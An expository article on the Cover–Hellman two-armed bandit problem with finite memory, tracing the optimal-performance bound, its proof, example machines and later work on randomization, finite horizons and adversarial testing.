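# The Cover–Hellman two-armed bandit with finite memory

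## What is the problem, and what counts as finite memory?

A two-armed bandit is a repeated choice between two options whose success rates the chooser does not fully know. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces two arms and can learn which pays better only by playing them. Statisticians began studying the problem in the early 1950s as a simple model of learning from experience. Two electrical engineers, Thomas Cover and Martin Hellman, later restricted the learner to a fixed number of memory states and a rule that never changes. In *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory* (1970), they found the exact upper limit on the share of plays such a learner can give to the better arm in the long run.

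### Two coins and two conflicts

A learner has two coins, A and B. One lands heads with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.8. The learner knows both numbers but not which coin has which. On each turn the learner picks a coin, tosses it and sees the result, and a head counts as a success. The two hypotheses are H₀, that coin A is better, and H₁, that coin B is better. They are equally likely before the first toss. Cover and Hellman also allow unequal prior probabilities for the hypotheses, and any two known probability distributions in place of the coins.

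The learner tries to maximise r, the long-run expected proportion of tosses that go to the better coin. The long-run rate of heads is 0.9r + 0.8(1 − r), or 0.8 + 0.1r, so maximising r also maximises the rate of heads. Picking a coin at random and sticking to it gives r = 1/2, while a learner who eventually makes almost no mistakes has r = 1.

Suppose the evidence so far leans towards A. The learner should toss A to have the best chance of a head on the next toss, but tossing B might be more informative and so improve many later choices. The likelihood ratio of an observation measures how informative it is. It is the number of times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Tails on B has probability 0.2 if A is the better coin, because B is then the 0.8 coin, and 0.1 if B is the better coin, so its likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of H₀.

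| Observation | Probability if A is better | Probability if B is better | Ratio, H₀ to H₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 |
| Tails on A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Heads on B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.889 |
| Tails on B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |

A learner with a perfect memory would multiply these ratios toss by toss. If the odds start even, three tails on B make them 8 to 1 that A is better. L is the largest ratio that a single toss can give in either direction, and here L = 2. For coins with biases 0.7 and 0.8, L is 1.5, and for biases 0.5 and 0.501 it is about 1.002. A larger L means that the two hypotheses are easier to tell apart.

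The table shows the conflict between winning and learning. If a learner leans towards A and keeps tossing it, the strongest support for that belief is a head, which multiplies the odds on A by 1.125. Only tails on B doubles the odds on A, and to see it the learner has to toss the coin that looks worse.

Limited memory adds another conflict, between testing the hypotheses and using the result. A good test needs many memory states to store the evidence. But the test is only useful if the learner then makes a long run of tosses based on its result, and measuring out that run also takes memory, since a memory with m states can only "count to m", as Cover and Hellman put it. They found, to their own surprise, that the learner doesn't have to divide the states between testing and playing, and can use every state for the test.

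### The m-state machine

An m-state machine is a learner whose whole memory is one of m states, numbered 1 to m. It has two rules. The choice rule fixes which coin comes next in each state, or the probability of each coin. The update rule takes the present state and the new observation (which coin, which face) and fixes the next state, or the odds of each possible next state. Write Tₙ for the state after toss n, eₙ for the coin and Yₙ for the outcome. Then

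eₙ = e(Tₙ₋₁) and Tₙ = f(Tₙ₋₁, eₙ, Yₙ).

The functions e and f use no other information about the past. They are also "time-invariant", meaning that they are the same at every toss, so the toss number n in these formulas is only a label. Both functions may be randomized, but the randomness must be independent of the observations, "to avoid cheating". Otherwise the source of randomness could hold a record of past tosses that isn't counted as memory.

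Memory size is measured only by the number of states, m, so eight states amount to three bits. Cover and Hellman warn that this measure excludes the work of computing e and f. It also excludes any device that supplies the randomness, and this omission drew an objection almost immediately.

The smallest interesting machine comes from the paper that introduced the bandit problem, *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952). The machine stays with a coin after heads and switches after tails, so it needs only two states, "toss A next" and "toss B next". Suppose A is the 0.9 coin and B is the 0.8 coin. The machine then leaves state A with probability 0.1 per toss and state B with probability 0.2. Over a long run it must leave A as often as it leaves B, so the fraction of time in A times 0.1 equals the fraction of time in B times 0.2. These fractions, called the machine's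 stationary distribution, are therefore 2/3 and 1/3. By symmetry, the machine would also spend two thirds of its time on B if B were the better coin, so r = 2/3, and about 87 tosses in a hundred come up heads.

The calculation has the same form for a larger machine. With equal prior odds, r is the average of two sums over the machine's states, one under each hypothesis. Under H₀, each term is the long-run fraction of time spent in a state times the probability of tossing A in that state. Under H₁, each term is the long-run fraction under H₁ times the probability of tossing B.

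The small example also shows why a fixed finite memory hurts. Because the machine can't store its earlier tosses, a single tail makes it leave the good coin on the millionth toss as readily as on the first. Even so, Robbins could show that the rule is much better than choosing a coin at random and sticking to it. At a dollar per head, the rule loses at most about 17 cents per toss against a player who knows the better coin, whatever the two biases are, while the random choice can lose 50 cents.

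### Unlimited memory, then a window

In 1952 Robbins wanted a rule that loses nothing in the long run, for two coins whose biases are entirely unknown. He thought the problem was a simplified form of the question "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience". His solution fixes two sparse lists of toss numbers in advance. The player must toss coin A on the tosses in one list, such as 1, 10, 100 and so on, and coin B on those in the other, such as 2, 20, 200 and so on. The player uses the coin with the higher average so far on every other toss.

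Because the forced tosses never stop, the player tosses each coin infinitely often, and by the law of large numbers each average settles at the coin's true rate. From some point on, the better coin has the higher average. The forced tosses also become ever rarer (with the lists above, 13 in the first million), so their share of all tosses goes to zero and r = 1. But this method needs unlimited memory, because the player has to keep a count of tosses and heads for each coin, and the number of possible counts grows without end.

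Robbins returned to the problem in 1956 with a restriction: the choice of coin may depend only on the last k tosses. Each toss leaves one of four possible records (A or B, heads or tails), so a window of k tosses has 4ᵏ possible contents, or 16 for two tosses and 1,024 for five. Every such player is an m-state machine with m = 4ᵏ, but its memory must hold exactly the last k tosses, so an outcome is lost after k further tosses however informative it was. The definition also doesn't extend well to outcomes that can take infinitely many values, such as measurements, because even a window of one toss then needs infinitely many states.

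The search for the best rule of this sort lasted more than a decade. Isbell continued it in 1959. Smith and Pyke (1965), in *The Robbins-Isbell Two-Armed-Bandit Problem with Finite Memory*, gave rules that were uniformly better than Robbins's and Isbell's, and conjectured that one member of a still larger class was the best of all. Samuels (1968), in *Randomized Rules for the Two-Armed-Bandit with Finite Memory*, then showed that suitable randomization improves every rule proposed until then. Smith and Pyke's candidate could therefore be optimal only among rules without randomization. When Cover and Hellman wrote, nobody had established an optimal rule for the window.

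### Automata in random media

In the Soviet Union, the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin and his followers had come to much the same problem by studying automata in "random media". An automaton with finitely many states picks an action, its surroundings reward or penalise the action with a fixed probability, and the automaton changes state accordingly. This is memory in the general sense of the m-state machine, not a window of recent trials. In *Comments on Automata in Random Media*, published in a Russian journal, Hellman and Cover (1970) pointed out that the bandit problem is equivalent to the basic question of how to design the best automaton, which Tsetlin's school had raised but not answered.

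The school had not answered the question partly because its aim was to model learning. It was content with "expedient" automata, which do better than alternating between the actions. Its analysis very often let the number of states tend to infinity, which shows whether a design can learn in principle but does little to show which of two designs makes better use of, say, eight states. Cover and Hellman remark that the interest in optimal m-state automata was lost along the way.

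### A clock is memory too

Cover had meanwhile found what looked like a complete answer in 1968, after sixteen years of work on the problem. He kept Robbins's window but let the rule depend on the toss number as well. Surprisingly, a window of two tosses is then enough to achieve r = 1, with no knowledge of the biases.

A learner has two bits of memory, which give it four states, and a clock. One bit records which coin is the favourite. The other records whether the tosses in the current block have all matched a set pattern so far. In the first block the pattern is k heads on A followed by k tails on B, and a full match makes A the favourite. In the next block it is k heads on B followed by k tails on A, and a full match makes B the favourite. The two blocks then repeat. If A lands heads with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.8, and k = 5, the pattern that favours A occurs about once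 in 5,300 attempts and the pattern that favours B about once in 305,000. After long testing, the odds that A is the favourite are therefore about 58 to 1. With k = 10 they exceed 3,300 to 1. The learner then plays the favourite for a stretch much longer than the tests before and after it, raises k, and tests again. If the number of attempts grows fast enough from one round to the next, the share of tosses on the worse coin falls to zero whatever the biases are.

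The two bits store very little here. The learner can tell from the toss number which coin to toss next, which face the plan requires, how long the block is, and when testing stops. Even a memory of only the last two tosses can store this kind of information, because it includes which coin was chosen. For example, a learner can preserve one bit forever by repeating the last coin.

Sources disagree about how much memory this takes. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, write that a rule with a clock solves the bandit problem with only two states. They seem to have used the number of remembered tosses as the number of states, but two tosses have sixteen possible records. Cover and Hellman say that four states are sufficient, which leaves open whether fewer would do.

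Berg and colleagues are right on the larger point that results of this kind come from not counting the clock as memory. If play stops after n tosses, one can build the clock into the machine with about log₂ n extra bits. For a million tosses that is 20 bits, and a four-state rule with a clock becomes a fixed rule with up to four million states. If play never stops, no finite number of states can hold the clock, so a "four-state" learner with a clock has in effect an unlimited memory that the state count leaves out.

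An example unrelated to bandits shows how much information such a clock can hold. *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter of a Coin* (Hirschler and Cover, 1975) describes a rule that uses eight states and a clock to judge whether a coin's probability of heads is rational. It makes only finitely many mistakes, except for a set of irrational values with total length zero. In its nth cycle, the rule checks the coin against the first n fractions on a fixed list, with ever finer accuracy, and it keeps its place in the list using only the toss number. Hirschler and Cover correctly present this as evidence that the task does not need an infinite memory of the data, though it does need an unbounded count of the tosses.

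Some learners do have an external clock, and for them the 1968 result stands: limited memory doesn't prevent r = 1. To measure the effect of memory alone, one has to remove the clock, which is why the 1970 paper requires time-invariant rules, which are the same at every toss. It also drops the window, so the machine may use its m states in any way. The problem is then to find r*, the least upper bound on r for a given m under such rules. With equal prior odds, r* depends only on m and L.

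## How well can an m-state machine do, and which machine comes closest?

When the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Cover and Hellman proved that the least upper bound on r for a machine with m states is

r* = Lᵐ⁻¹ / (Lᵐ⁻¹ + 1).

At the limit r*, the odds of playing the better coin, r*/(1 − r*), are Lᵐ⁻¹. A single state therefore gives even odds, and each further state multiplies the odds by L. For coins with biases 0.9 and 0.8, L is 2, and the limit is 2/3 with two states, 4/5 with three and 16/17 with five. With eight states it is 128/129, which leaves less than one toss in a hundred for the worse coin. Robbins's two-state machine reaches 2/3 on these coins, so no other two-state machine can beat it on them.

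A machine needs far more memory when the coins are hard to tell apart. For biases 0.5 and 0.501, L is about 1.002, and a machine with 500 states can play the better coin at most about 73% of the time. Reaching 99% would take about 2,300 states.

### Why no machine can do better

The proof limits how differently any machine can behave under the two hypotheses. The probability of moving from state i to state j on one toss is a sum over the four possible observations, heads or tails on either coin. Each term is the product of three probabilities: that the machine tosses that coin in state i, that the coin shows that face, and that the update rule then picks j. Only the second depends on which coin is better, and it changes by a factor of at most L, so the probability of the whole move also changes by at most that factor.

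For each state, let λ be the long-run fraction of time the machine spends there under H₀ (A is better) divided by the fraction under H₁ (B is better). If we number the states in order of increasing λ and draw a line between state i and state i + 1, then over a long run the machine must cross this line upwards as often as downwards. Let F₀ be the rate of crossings in each direction under H₀, and F₁ the rate under H₁.

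- Every upward crossing starts in a state whose ratio is at most λᵢ, and the move itself is at most L times as probable under H₀ as under H₁. So F₀ ≤ L λᵢ F₁.
- Every downward crossing starts in a state whose ratio is at least λᵢ₊₁, and the move is at least 1/L times as probable under H₀. So F₀ ≥ λᵢ₊₁ F₁ / L.

Together these give λᵢ₊₁ ≤ L² λᵢ, so neighbouring ratios differ by a factor of at most L². Cover and Hellman took this step from their companion paper, *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970), in which the learner only has to judge which hypothesis is true. The argument assumes that the machine can get from any state to any other. Leaving out machines that can get trapped in part of their memory does not weaken the bound, because they do no better than the best machine with one state fewer.

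What remains is to turn the ratios into success rates. Write r₀ for the value of r when A is better and r₁ for its value when B is better. The machine tosses A a fraction r₀ of the time under H₀ and 1 − r₁ of the time under H₁. No state has a ratio above λₘ, so r₀ ≤ λₘ(1 − r₁). It tosses B a fraction 1 − r₀ of the time under H₀ and r₁ under H₁, and no state has a ratio below λ₁, so λ₁r₁ ≤ 1 − r₀. There are m − 1 gaps between m states, so λₘ is at most L²⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ times λ₁. Multiplying the two inequalities gives

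r₀r₁ ≤ L²⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ (1 − r₀)(1 − r₁).

With equal priors, r is the average of r₀ and r₁. For a fixed sum of the error rates 1 − r₀ and 1 − r₁, the inequality is easiest to satisfy when the two rates are equal. The best case is therefore r₀ = r₁ = r, and taking square roots gives the theorem, r/(1 − r) ≤ Lᵐ⁻¹.

Unequal priors shift the best balance between r₀ and r₁. If the prior odds are greater than L²⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ to 1 (4 to 1 for two states and L = 2), the best policy is to always play the coin that the prior favours.

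### A machine with three states

To come close to the bound, a machine needs a gap of L² between every pair of neighbouring states and must spend almost all its time in the two end states. Geiger, Eloy and Wyart (2021) explain why a chain of states is best for this in *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP*. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem whose true state the learner cannot see directly.) A machine that moves along a chain one step at a time, and only on the strongest evidence, can achieve the largest possible gap at every link.

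If the two coins have biases 0.2 and 0.1, a head is twice as probable on the better coin, while a tail is only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, times as probable on the worse one. So L = 2, and only heads should move the machine. In Cover and Hellman's three-state design, heads on A moves the machine up a state and heads on B moves it down a state. It stays put after tails or when there is no further state in that direction. In state 2 it tosses each coin with probability 1/2. In state 3 it tosses B with a small probability δ/2 and A otherwise. In state 1 it tosses A with probability δ/2 and B otherwise.

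Suppose A is the better coin. The probability of each move per toss is then:

- from state 1 to state 2, δ/2 × 0.2 = 0.1δ
- from state 2 to state 1, 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05
- from state 2 to state 3, 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1
- from state 3 to state 2, δ/2 × 0.1 = 0.05δ.

In the long run the machine moves from state 1 to state 2 as often as it moves back, so it spends 2δ times as long in state 2 as in state 1. By the same balance between states 2 and 3, it spends 2/δ times as long in state 3 as in state 2. The three states therefore have long-run weights 1 : 2δ : 4. Adding up the tosses of A in each state gives r = (4 − δ/2)/(5 + 2δ), and by symmetry r is the same if B is the better coin.

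| δ | r | Average stay in the wrong end state | Average stay in the right end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.760 | 100 plays | 200 plays |
| 0.01 | 0.796 | 1,000 plays | 2,000 plays |
| 0.001 | 0.7996 | 10,000 plays | 20,000 plays |
| 0, starting in the middle | 0.667 | for ever | for ever |

As δ shrinks, r tends to 4/5, the limit for three states. The machine spends four times as long in the correct end state as in the wrong one, for two reasons. It moves there from the middle twice as often, because the better coin lands heads twice as often. It also stays there twice as long per visit, because the rare test tosses in that state use the worse coin, so the head that would send the machine back takes twice as long to appear.

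Setting δ to zero removes the second advantage. The machine then stays forever in the first end state it reaches, and from the middle it reaches the correct one only 2/3 of the time, no better than a two-state machine can do. The loss grows with memory. A five-state machine that starts in the middle with δ = 0 ends on the better coin 4/5 of the time, while small positive values of δ bring r close to 16/17. Cover and Hellman call the result of δ = 0 "vastly inferior".

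This is why, in general, no machine is optimal. Any positive δ leaves r a little below r*, and a smaller δ always improves it, but δ = 0 is much worse. The machines are ε-optimal, meaning that for any ε > 0, some δ brings r within ε of r*. The drawback is that a machine with a very small δ goes a very long time between switching arms, which matters if play is limited.

### When tails is the informative outcome

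For biases 0.9 and 0.8, tails is stronger evidence than heads, so a tail on B should move the machine up and a tail on A should move it down. Cover and Hellman give a second machine for such coins. Like the first, it chooses each coin half the time in the middle and almost always chooses the favoured coin at the ends.

There seems to be a slip here. The machine for heads can leave an end state only when it tosses the coin it rarely plays there, whereas the machine for tails can leave when it tosses the coin it plays almost all the time, so it leaves quickly. By a calculation that is not in the paper, if A is the better coin and δ is close to zero, a three-state machine with the printed choice probabilities moves up from state 1 with probability 0.2 per toss and down from state 3 with probability 0.1. From state 2 it moves up with probability 0.1 and down with probability 0.05. In the long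 run, it divides its time among states 1, 2 and 3 in the ratio 1 : 4 : 4. It therefore spends 4/9 of its time in state 2, where half its tosses use the worse coin, and r is only 2/3.

A tail counts against the coin that produced it however the coins and hypotheses are labeled, so exchanging their labels, as Cover and Hellman propose for such cases, doesn't help.

The update rule needs a small change. In an end state, the machine should always play the favoured coin and, after a tail on that coin, leave only with probability δ. The weights then become 1 : 4δ : 4, and r tends to 4/5 as δ shrinks. The same change works for any number of states, so the theorem still holds and only the description of the machine needs correcting. The original machine for testing a single coin already worked this way. As Berg and colleagues describe it, contrary evidence in an end state moves the machine back only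 if an extra, independent coin with a small probability of heads comes up heads.

Geiger and colleagues use the same kind of exit in a machine that never tosses the disfavoured coin as a test. Half of its states play A and half play B. Each head raises its confidence in the current coin by one level and each tail lowers it by one, except that at the highest level it steps down after a tail only with a small probability. A tail at the lowest level makes it switch coins. When the biases add up to 1, as 0.6 and 0.4 do, heads and tails are equally informative and this machine also approaches r*. For 0.9 and 0.8, however, their general formula gives a limit of 9/11 (about 0.82) with four states in the chain, while r* is 8/9 (about 0.89). The machine falls short because it moves a whole step after each head, which is weak evidence with these coins, and so wastes part of its memory.

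In some problems, a machine can make exits rare without randomizing. Cover and Hellman give the example of two arms with normally distributed payoffs of variance 1, one with mean +1 and the other with mean −1. The likelihood ratio grows without limit as the payoff falls, so L is infinite and r* = 1 even for two states. Their machine plays one arm until a payoff falls below −R, then switches to the other. With R = 3, it leaves the worse arm about once in 44 plays and the better arm about once in 31,600, which gives r of about 0.9986. Increasing R can bring r as close to 1 as desired, but r never reaches 1.

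### Testing and earning do not compete

If the learner only had to name the better coin and could choose which coin to toss, the lowest long-run error rate it could approach with m states and equal priors would be 1/(Lᵐ⁻¹ + 1), which is exactly 1 − r*. So the learner loses nothing by having to collect heads as well as test the coins. It tests in the middle states, where it spends a vanishing share of its time, and collects nearly all of its heads in the end states. This depends on the symmetry of the problem and on having unlimited time. Cover and Hellman note that unlimited memory does not in general remove the conflict between testing and collecting heads, except in a symmetric version of the bandit problem that Feldman had solved in 1962.

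The second coin also makes the test more accurate. Hellman and Cover showed that when a learner has only one coin and must judge whether its bias is 0.9 or 0.8, the lowest possible error depends on γ, the largest likelihood ratio a toss can give divided by the smallest. A head gives 1.125 and a tail gives 0.5, so γ is 2.25. With equal priors the lowest error is 1/(γ⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² + 1), or about 0.31 for three states. With two coins, a tail on the other coin doubles the odds that the first has bias 0.9, so γ rises to 2/0.5 = 4 and the error falls to 0.20. With five states the error is about 0.16 for one coin and 0.06 for two. The second coin lowers the error unless the two biases add up to 1, in which case a head and a tail on a single coin are equally strong evidence.

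### Coins with unknown biases

The rules of the three-state machine above don't use the biases 0.2 and 0.1; they only require heads to be the more informative outcome. If the higher bias is p and the lower is q, the likelihood ratio is p/q for heads and (1 − q)/(1 − p) for tails. Heads has the larger ratio when p(1 − p) > q(1 − q), or equivalently (p − q)(1 − p − q) > 0. Since p > q, this holds exactly when p + q < 1.

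The designer therefore needs to know only whether the biases add up to more or less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, both machines are equally good. If each arm is equally likely to be the better one and both arms pay out less than half the time, the machine that moves on heads is the right one whatever the exact rates are. The rates still determine r* and how small δ must be to come within a given distance of it.

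A wrong guess about the sum can lower r substantially. On coins with biases 0.9 and 0.8, a three-state machine that moves on heads has odds of only 1.125² to 1 of playing the better coin, so r is about 0.56 at best, compared with 0.80 for the corrected machine that moves on tails.

### More than two experiments

Because testing is separate from earning, Cover and Hellman can also extend the result to any number of experiments, as long as there are only two hypotheses. Each hypothesis fixes the distribution of outcomes for every experiment, and some experiments may be worth doing only for the information they provide.

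Suppose the learner also has a coin C, which lands heads with probability 1/4 if A is better and 3/4 if B is better. C is a worse coin to play than A or B under either hypothesis, but each toss changes the odds between the two hypotheses by a factor of 3. A three-state machine can toss C in the middle state, and in each end state play the favoured coin and only rarely toss C as a test. If it changes state only in response to tosses of C, its limit is 9/10, compared with 4/5 when it has only A and B.

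A machine of this kind needs at most four experiments, however many are available. Two are the tests that give the strongest evidence for each hypothesis, and the others are those with the highest expected payoff in each end state, given the odds there. In the middle states, the machine divides its plays between the two tests. Cover and Hellman also solved this version for unequal priors and general payoffs, but they wrote that an extension to more than two hypotheses "does not appear easy".

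## How far does the answer depend on randomness, time and prior knowledge?

The limit r* applies to a learner that can randomize freely, has unlimited time and must distinguish exactly two hypotheses. The assumption of free randomization was the first to be criticized, four months after the paper appeared. Most of the work on these assumptions studies the simpler problem of testing a single coin's bias, where the same questions arise because the best machines also randomize.

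### Is a source of chance a kind of memory?

Chandrasekaran (1970), in *Finite-memory hypothesis testing*, objected that the proposed machines contain "hidden memory-consuming elements" and so are not optimal. If a machine must leave an end state on only one contrary toss in a thousand, something has to produce an event that rare. In a digital computer, that something has states of its own. Chandrasekaran set out three possible definitions of finite memory, from the strictest to the loosest:

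- Every source of chance counts as memory, even if it is independent of the data. Only deterministic machines, which use no chance at all, then have a truly finite memory.
- Memory that holds no data doesn't count. The choice and update rules are fixed functions, but they may take the output of an independent random source as an extra input. Cover and Hellman's machines fit this definition.
- Only the states of the machine count, and its rules may use chance in any way.

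Chandrasekaran also conjectured that randomisation saves exactly one bit of memory, whatever the memory's size. This is nearly right when the two biases add up to 1. A plain counter moves up after heads and down after tails, and has no rare exits. With biases of 0.6 and 0.4 and eight states, it errs 16.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the best randomised machine of the same size. The counter needs 14 states to match that, slightly less than twice as many, and doubling the number of states takes one more bit of memory.

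Cover and Hellman replied in the same issue. They wrote that they had deliberately left computing the rules out of the memory count, while Chandrasekaran wanted to count the random part of that computation. Whether generating randomness takes memory depends on the application, and with continuous measurements, such as normally distributed payoffs, the data can supply the rare events. Chandrasekaran had set such cases aside because exact measurement would take infinite memory. Cover and Hellman answered that the machine only has to determine roughly which side of a boundary a measurement falls on.

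They also showed that the one-bit conjecture fails badly for other pairs of biases. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.01 or 0.001. Tails are so common under both hypotheses that a plain counter spends nearly all its time in its lowest state, so it errs about half the time, however many states it has. A randomised machine can cancel this drift toward the bottom by leaving the top state much more rarely than the bottom one. Here γ is about 10.1 and, by Hellman and Cover's formula, the lowest error is 0.24 for two states, 0.09 for three and just under 0.01 for five.

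The example also illustrates Chandrasekaran's worry. By a calculation that is not in the reply, the five-state machine must ignore all but about one in ten billion of the tails it sees in its top state. A run of 33 heads from a fair coin is about that rare, but counting the run takes about 33 states, so the hidden counter is several times larger than the visible machine. Even so, the machine and counter together have fewer than 40 states and are far better than a counter that never learns anything.

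### What a machine can do without chance

*On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proved that randomisation can save an arbitrarily large amount of memory. For any number of states m, there are problems in which every deterministic m-state machine does little better than guessing, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right.

Coins that rarely land heads show how much randomisation can help. The long-run fraction of time that a deterministic machine spends in each state is a ratio of polynomials in the coin's bias (its probability of heads), so it approaches a limit as the bias shrinks to zero. Since there are only finitely many deterministic machines with m states, we can pick two biases so small that all these machines behave almost identically under both. The larger bias can still be 10,000 times the smaller, in which case a randomised machine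 with two states errs only about 1% of the time.

Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that for any given problem there is a fixed number b such that a deterministic machine with b extra bits does better than the best randomised machine, however large the memory. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible because b depends on the problem. With the memory fixed, b can be made arbitrarily large by changing the problem, but for any one problem b becomes a negligible fraction of the total memory as the memory grows.

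Hellman's proof needs only a deterministic machine whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of states. If one bias is above 1/2 and the other below, the plain counter works because it drifts up under one hypothesis and down under the other. If both biases are on the same side of 1/2, Hellman groups the tosses into blocks. With biases of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the machine can move up a level after a block of 12 heads and down a level if the block starts with a tail. The probabilities of moving up and down are 0.28 and 0.10 for the 0.9 coin, and 0.07 and 0.20 for the 0.8 coin, so the machine drifts up with the first coin and down with the second. However, each level needs up to 33 states to keep track of the block.

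Nearly fifty years later, Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, analysed a more economical machine. It waits for either a long run of heads or a long run of tails, and whichever comes first settles its answer for good. Such runs are rare, but waiting costs nothing when tosses are unlimited, and the memory only has to hold the length of the current run. For 0.9 against 0.8, the machine can wait for 56 heads or 6 tails. It then has 63 states and an error of 0.9%. The formulas give these sizes for an error below 1%:

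| Machine | States needed for 0.9 against 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Hellman and Cover's randomised machine | 13 |
| Berg and colleagues' run detector | 63 |
| Hellman's block machine | at most 330 |

Doing without chance therefore costs a little over two bits here.

Berg and colleagues also proved a limit on all deterministic machines. In such a machine, every possible move is at least as likely as the coin's less likely face. Some state must therefore be fairly common under both hypotheses, and the machine must often be wrong there. For biases of 0.999 and 0.4, adding a state to a deterministic machine can reduce its error in the long run by a factor of at most about 2.25, and the run detector achieves about 2.14. For randomised machines, the factor is nearly 39. As the first bias approaches 1, the factor for randomised machines grows without bound, while the factor for deterministic machines never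 exceeds 2.5.

The bandit does not always need chance. Robbins's two-state rule uses none and still reaches r* for coins such as 0.9 and 0.8.

### When play ends

The theorem concerns endless play. When play is limited, the exit parameter δ can be too small as well as too large. Samaniego (1975), in *On testing simple hypotheses in finite time with Hellman-Cover automata*, studied this for a symmetric problem with one coin and a fixed number of tosses n, and found that the best δ shrinks in proportion to ln n / n.

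A rough argument explains the rate. The machine spends a share of its time proportional to δ in the middle states, which carry little information about which arm is better, and this adds error proportional to δ. If the machine first reaches the wrong end state, it also needs time to recover, and the remaining error from this falls like e^(−kδn) for some constant k. The sum of the two errors is smallest when δ is close to ln n / (kn).

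In a bandit every play counts, not just the final answer, which changes the rate. Geiger and colleagues studied two arms whose success rates add up to 1, where play restarts with a small probability s after each turn, so a typical run lasts 1/s plays. This is mathematically the same as discounting future rewards. For their confidence-tracking machine, the best exit probability δ grows as √s, because this again minimizes the sum of two losses. A wrong first choice lasts about 1/δ plays, a share s/δ of the run, while exits from the correct end state waste a share proportional to δ. Geiger and colleagues note that an economic model of hypothesis testing had given a similar law.

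If the three-state machine for biases of 0.2 and 0.1 restarts from the middle state after 1,000 tosses on average, then with δ = 0.001 it plays the better coin only about 68% of the time, compared with nearly 80% in endless play. The best δ is then about 0.05, which gives 75%. For runs a hundred times longer, the best δ is about 0.006, which gives 79.5%, almost the limit of 80%.

The study mainly aimed to compare two kinds of memory. In one, the learner can move freely between M states and also knows the last arm and the last reward, which makes 4M possible situations. In very long runs, the confidence machine does as well as the best Cover–Hellman machine with 2M states, so no machine with 2M states, one bit less than the confidence machine's total of 4M, could beat it. One bit can still make a large difference. With M = 4 and success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the confidence machine plays the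 better arm 94.5% of the time, while r* for 16 states is 99.8%.

The other kind of memory is Robbins's window of recent plays. Geiger and colleagues found a surprisingly good rule for it. The learner usually repeats the arm it played k turns ago, where k is the length of the window, so the same pattern of arms repeats. With k = 3, the possible patterns are AAA, AAB, ABB and BBB, up to rotation, and the learner's choices preserve the current pattern for as long as needed. The learner considers changing one letter only when all the remembered results favour the same arm, for example when every A has paid and every B has failed. Even then, it makes the change only with a small probability. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, this rule can approach 97.5% of plays on the better arm while remembering only three plays.

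The share of plays on the worse arm falls roughly exponentially in 2ᵏ, but the general result relies on an unproved conjecture about how such patterns can be ordered. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture for prime lengths up to 37. Geiger and colleagues conjecture that the rule is the best possible for a window, and they found nothing better in numerical searches for k = 3 and 4.

The free memory is more powerful in theory because it can imitate any window, but it was harder to train. When Geiger and colleagues started from random rules and improved them step by step, the free memory stayed far from its optimum and did worse than a window with the same total number of situations. Forcing its states into a chain helped, but training came close to the best rule only when it started nearby. The 1970 bound gives the best performance possible with a given memory size, but a learning procedure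 may fail to find a machine that comes close to it.

Little is known about the general trade-off between memory and time. In their 2023 survey, Berg and colleagues write that they know of no non-trivial problem for which anyone has worked it out in full. Having less memory can greatly increase the time needed. In one problem they describe, a learner must find a hidden string of d bits from random clues, each giving the parity (odd or even) of a random selection of the bits. A learner who can store about d² bits needs only about d clues. Ran Raz proved that with fewer than d²/25 bits of memory, the number of clues needed is exponential in d.

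### Knowing less about the coins

Prior odds matter little once the memory is large. By the formula in Hellman's paper, if one hypothesis is initially four times as likely as the other, the lowest error for one coin is about 80% of what it is with even odds. For biases of 0.9 and 0.8, adding one memory state reduces the error more, by about a third.

Adding a third hypothesis undermines much more of the theory. The two-hypothesis proof orders the states by a single likelihood ratio, but with three hypotheses each state has several ratios, which may order the states differently. Hellman reported that the optimum was unknown for both randomised and deterministic machines. The error can still fall exponentially. Hellman's machine for several hypotheses is a star with one arm of states for each hypothesis. Evidence for the current hypothesis moves the machine outwards, and other evidence moves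 it inwards. At the centre, further contrary evidence sends it to the next arm. To separate biases of 0.75, 0.4 and 0.2, for instance, it can toss the coin 100 times and check whether the number of heads is above 60, between 30 and 60, or below 30.

Yakowitz (1974), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing by Finite Memory Algorithms*, proved that small automata can in general handle any finite number of simple hypotheses, often with one state for each. The error can still be high, however. With two states and biases of 0.9 and 0.8, even the best machine is wrong 40% of the time. According to Berg and colleagues' survey, Koplowitz showed that a machine with a free clock can make the error vanish if and only if it has at least one more state than there are hypotheses.

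The learner may also not know the exact biases, or the biases may change from toss to toss. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, study the worst case. Each hypothesis allows a set of distributions, and an adversary picks one of them for each observation after seeing all past observations and machine states. The machine is randomised and follows a fixed rule.

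The adversary gains little from this information. Suppose the bias may lie anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95 under one hypothesis and from 0.7 to 0.8 under the other. The adversary can do no better than to use the closest pair, 0.85 and 0.8, at every toss. The guarantee for the original machine designed for that pair still holds. Keeping the error below 1% takes 28 states, compared with 13 for fixed biases of 0.9 and 0.8. The whole increase comes from the smaller gap between the biases.

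In general, the hardest pair of distributions determines how fast the error falls, and Managoli and Prabhakaran's upper and lower bounds differ by at most one state. Sometimes the machine has to change, because no single outcome is good evidence against every choice the adversary could make. In one of their examples with three outcomes, the best machine always moves up after one outcome, moves up a third of the time after another, and moves down after the last. With five states, its worst-case error is at most 6.7%, and no five-state machine can get below 5.9%.

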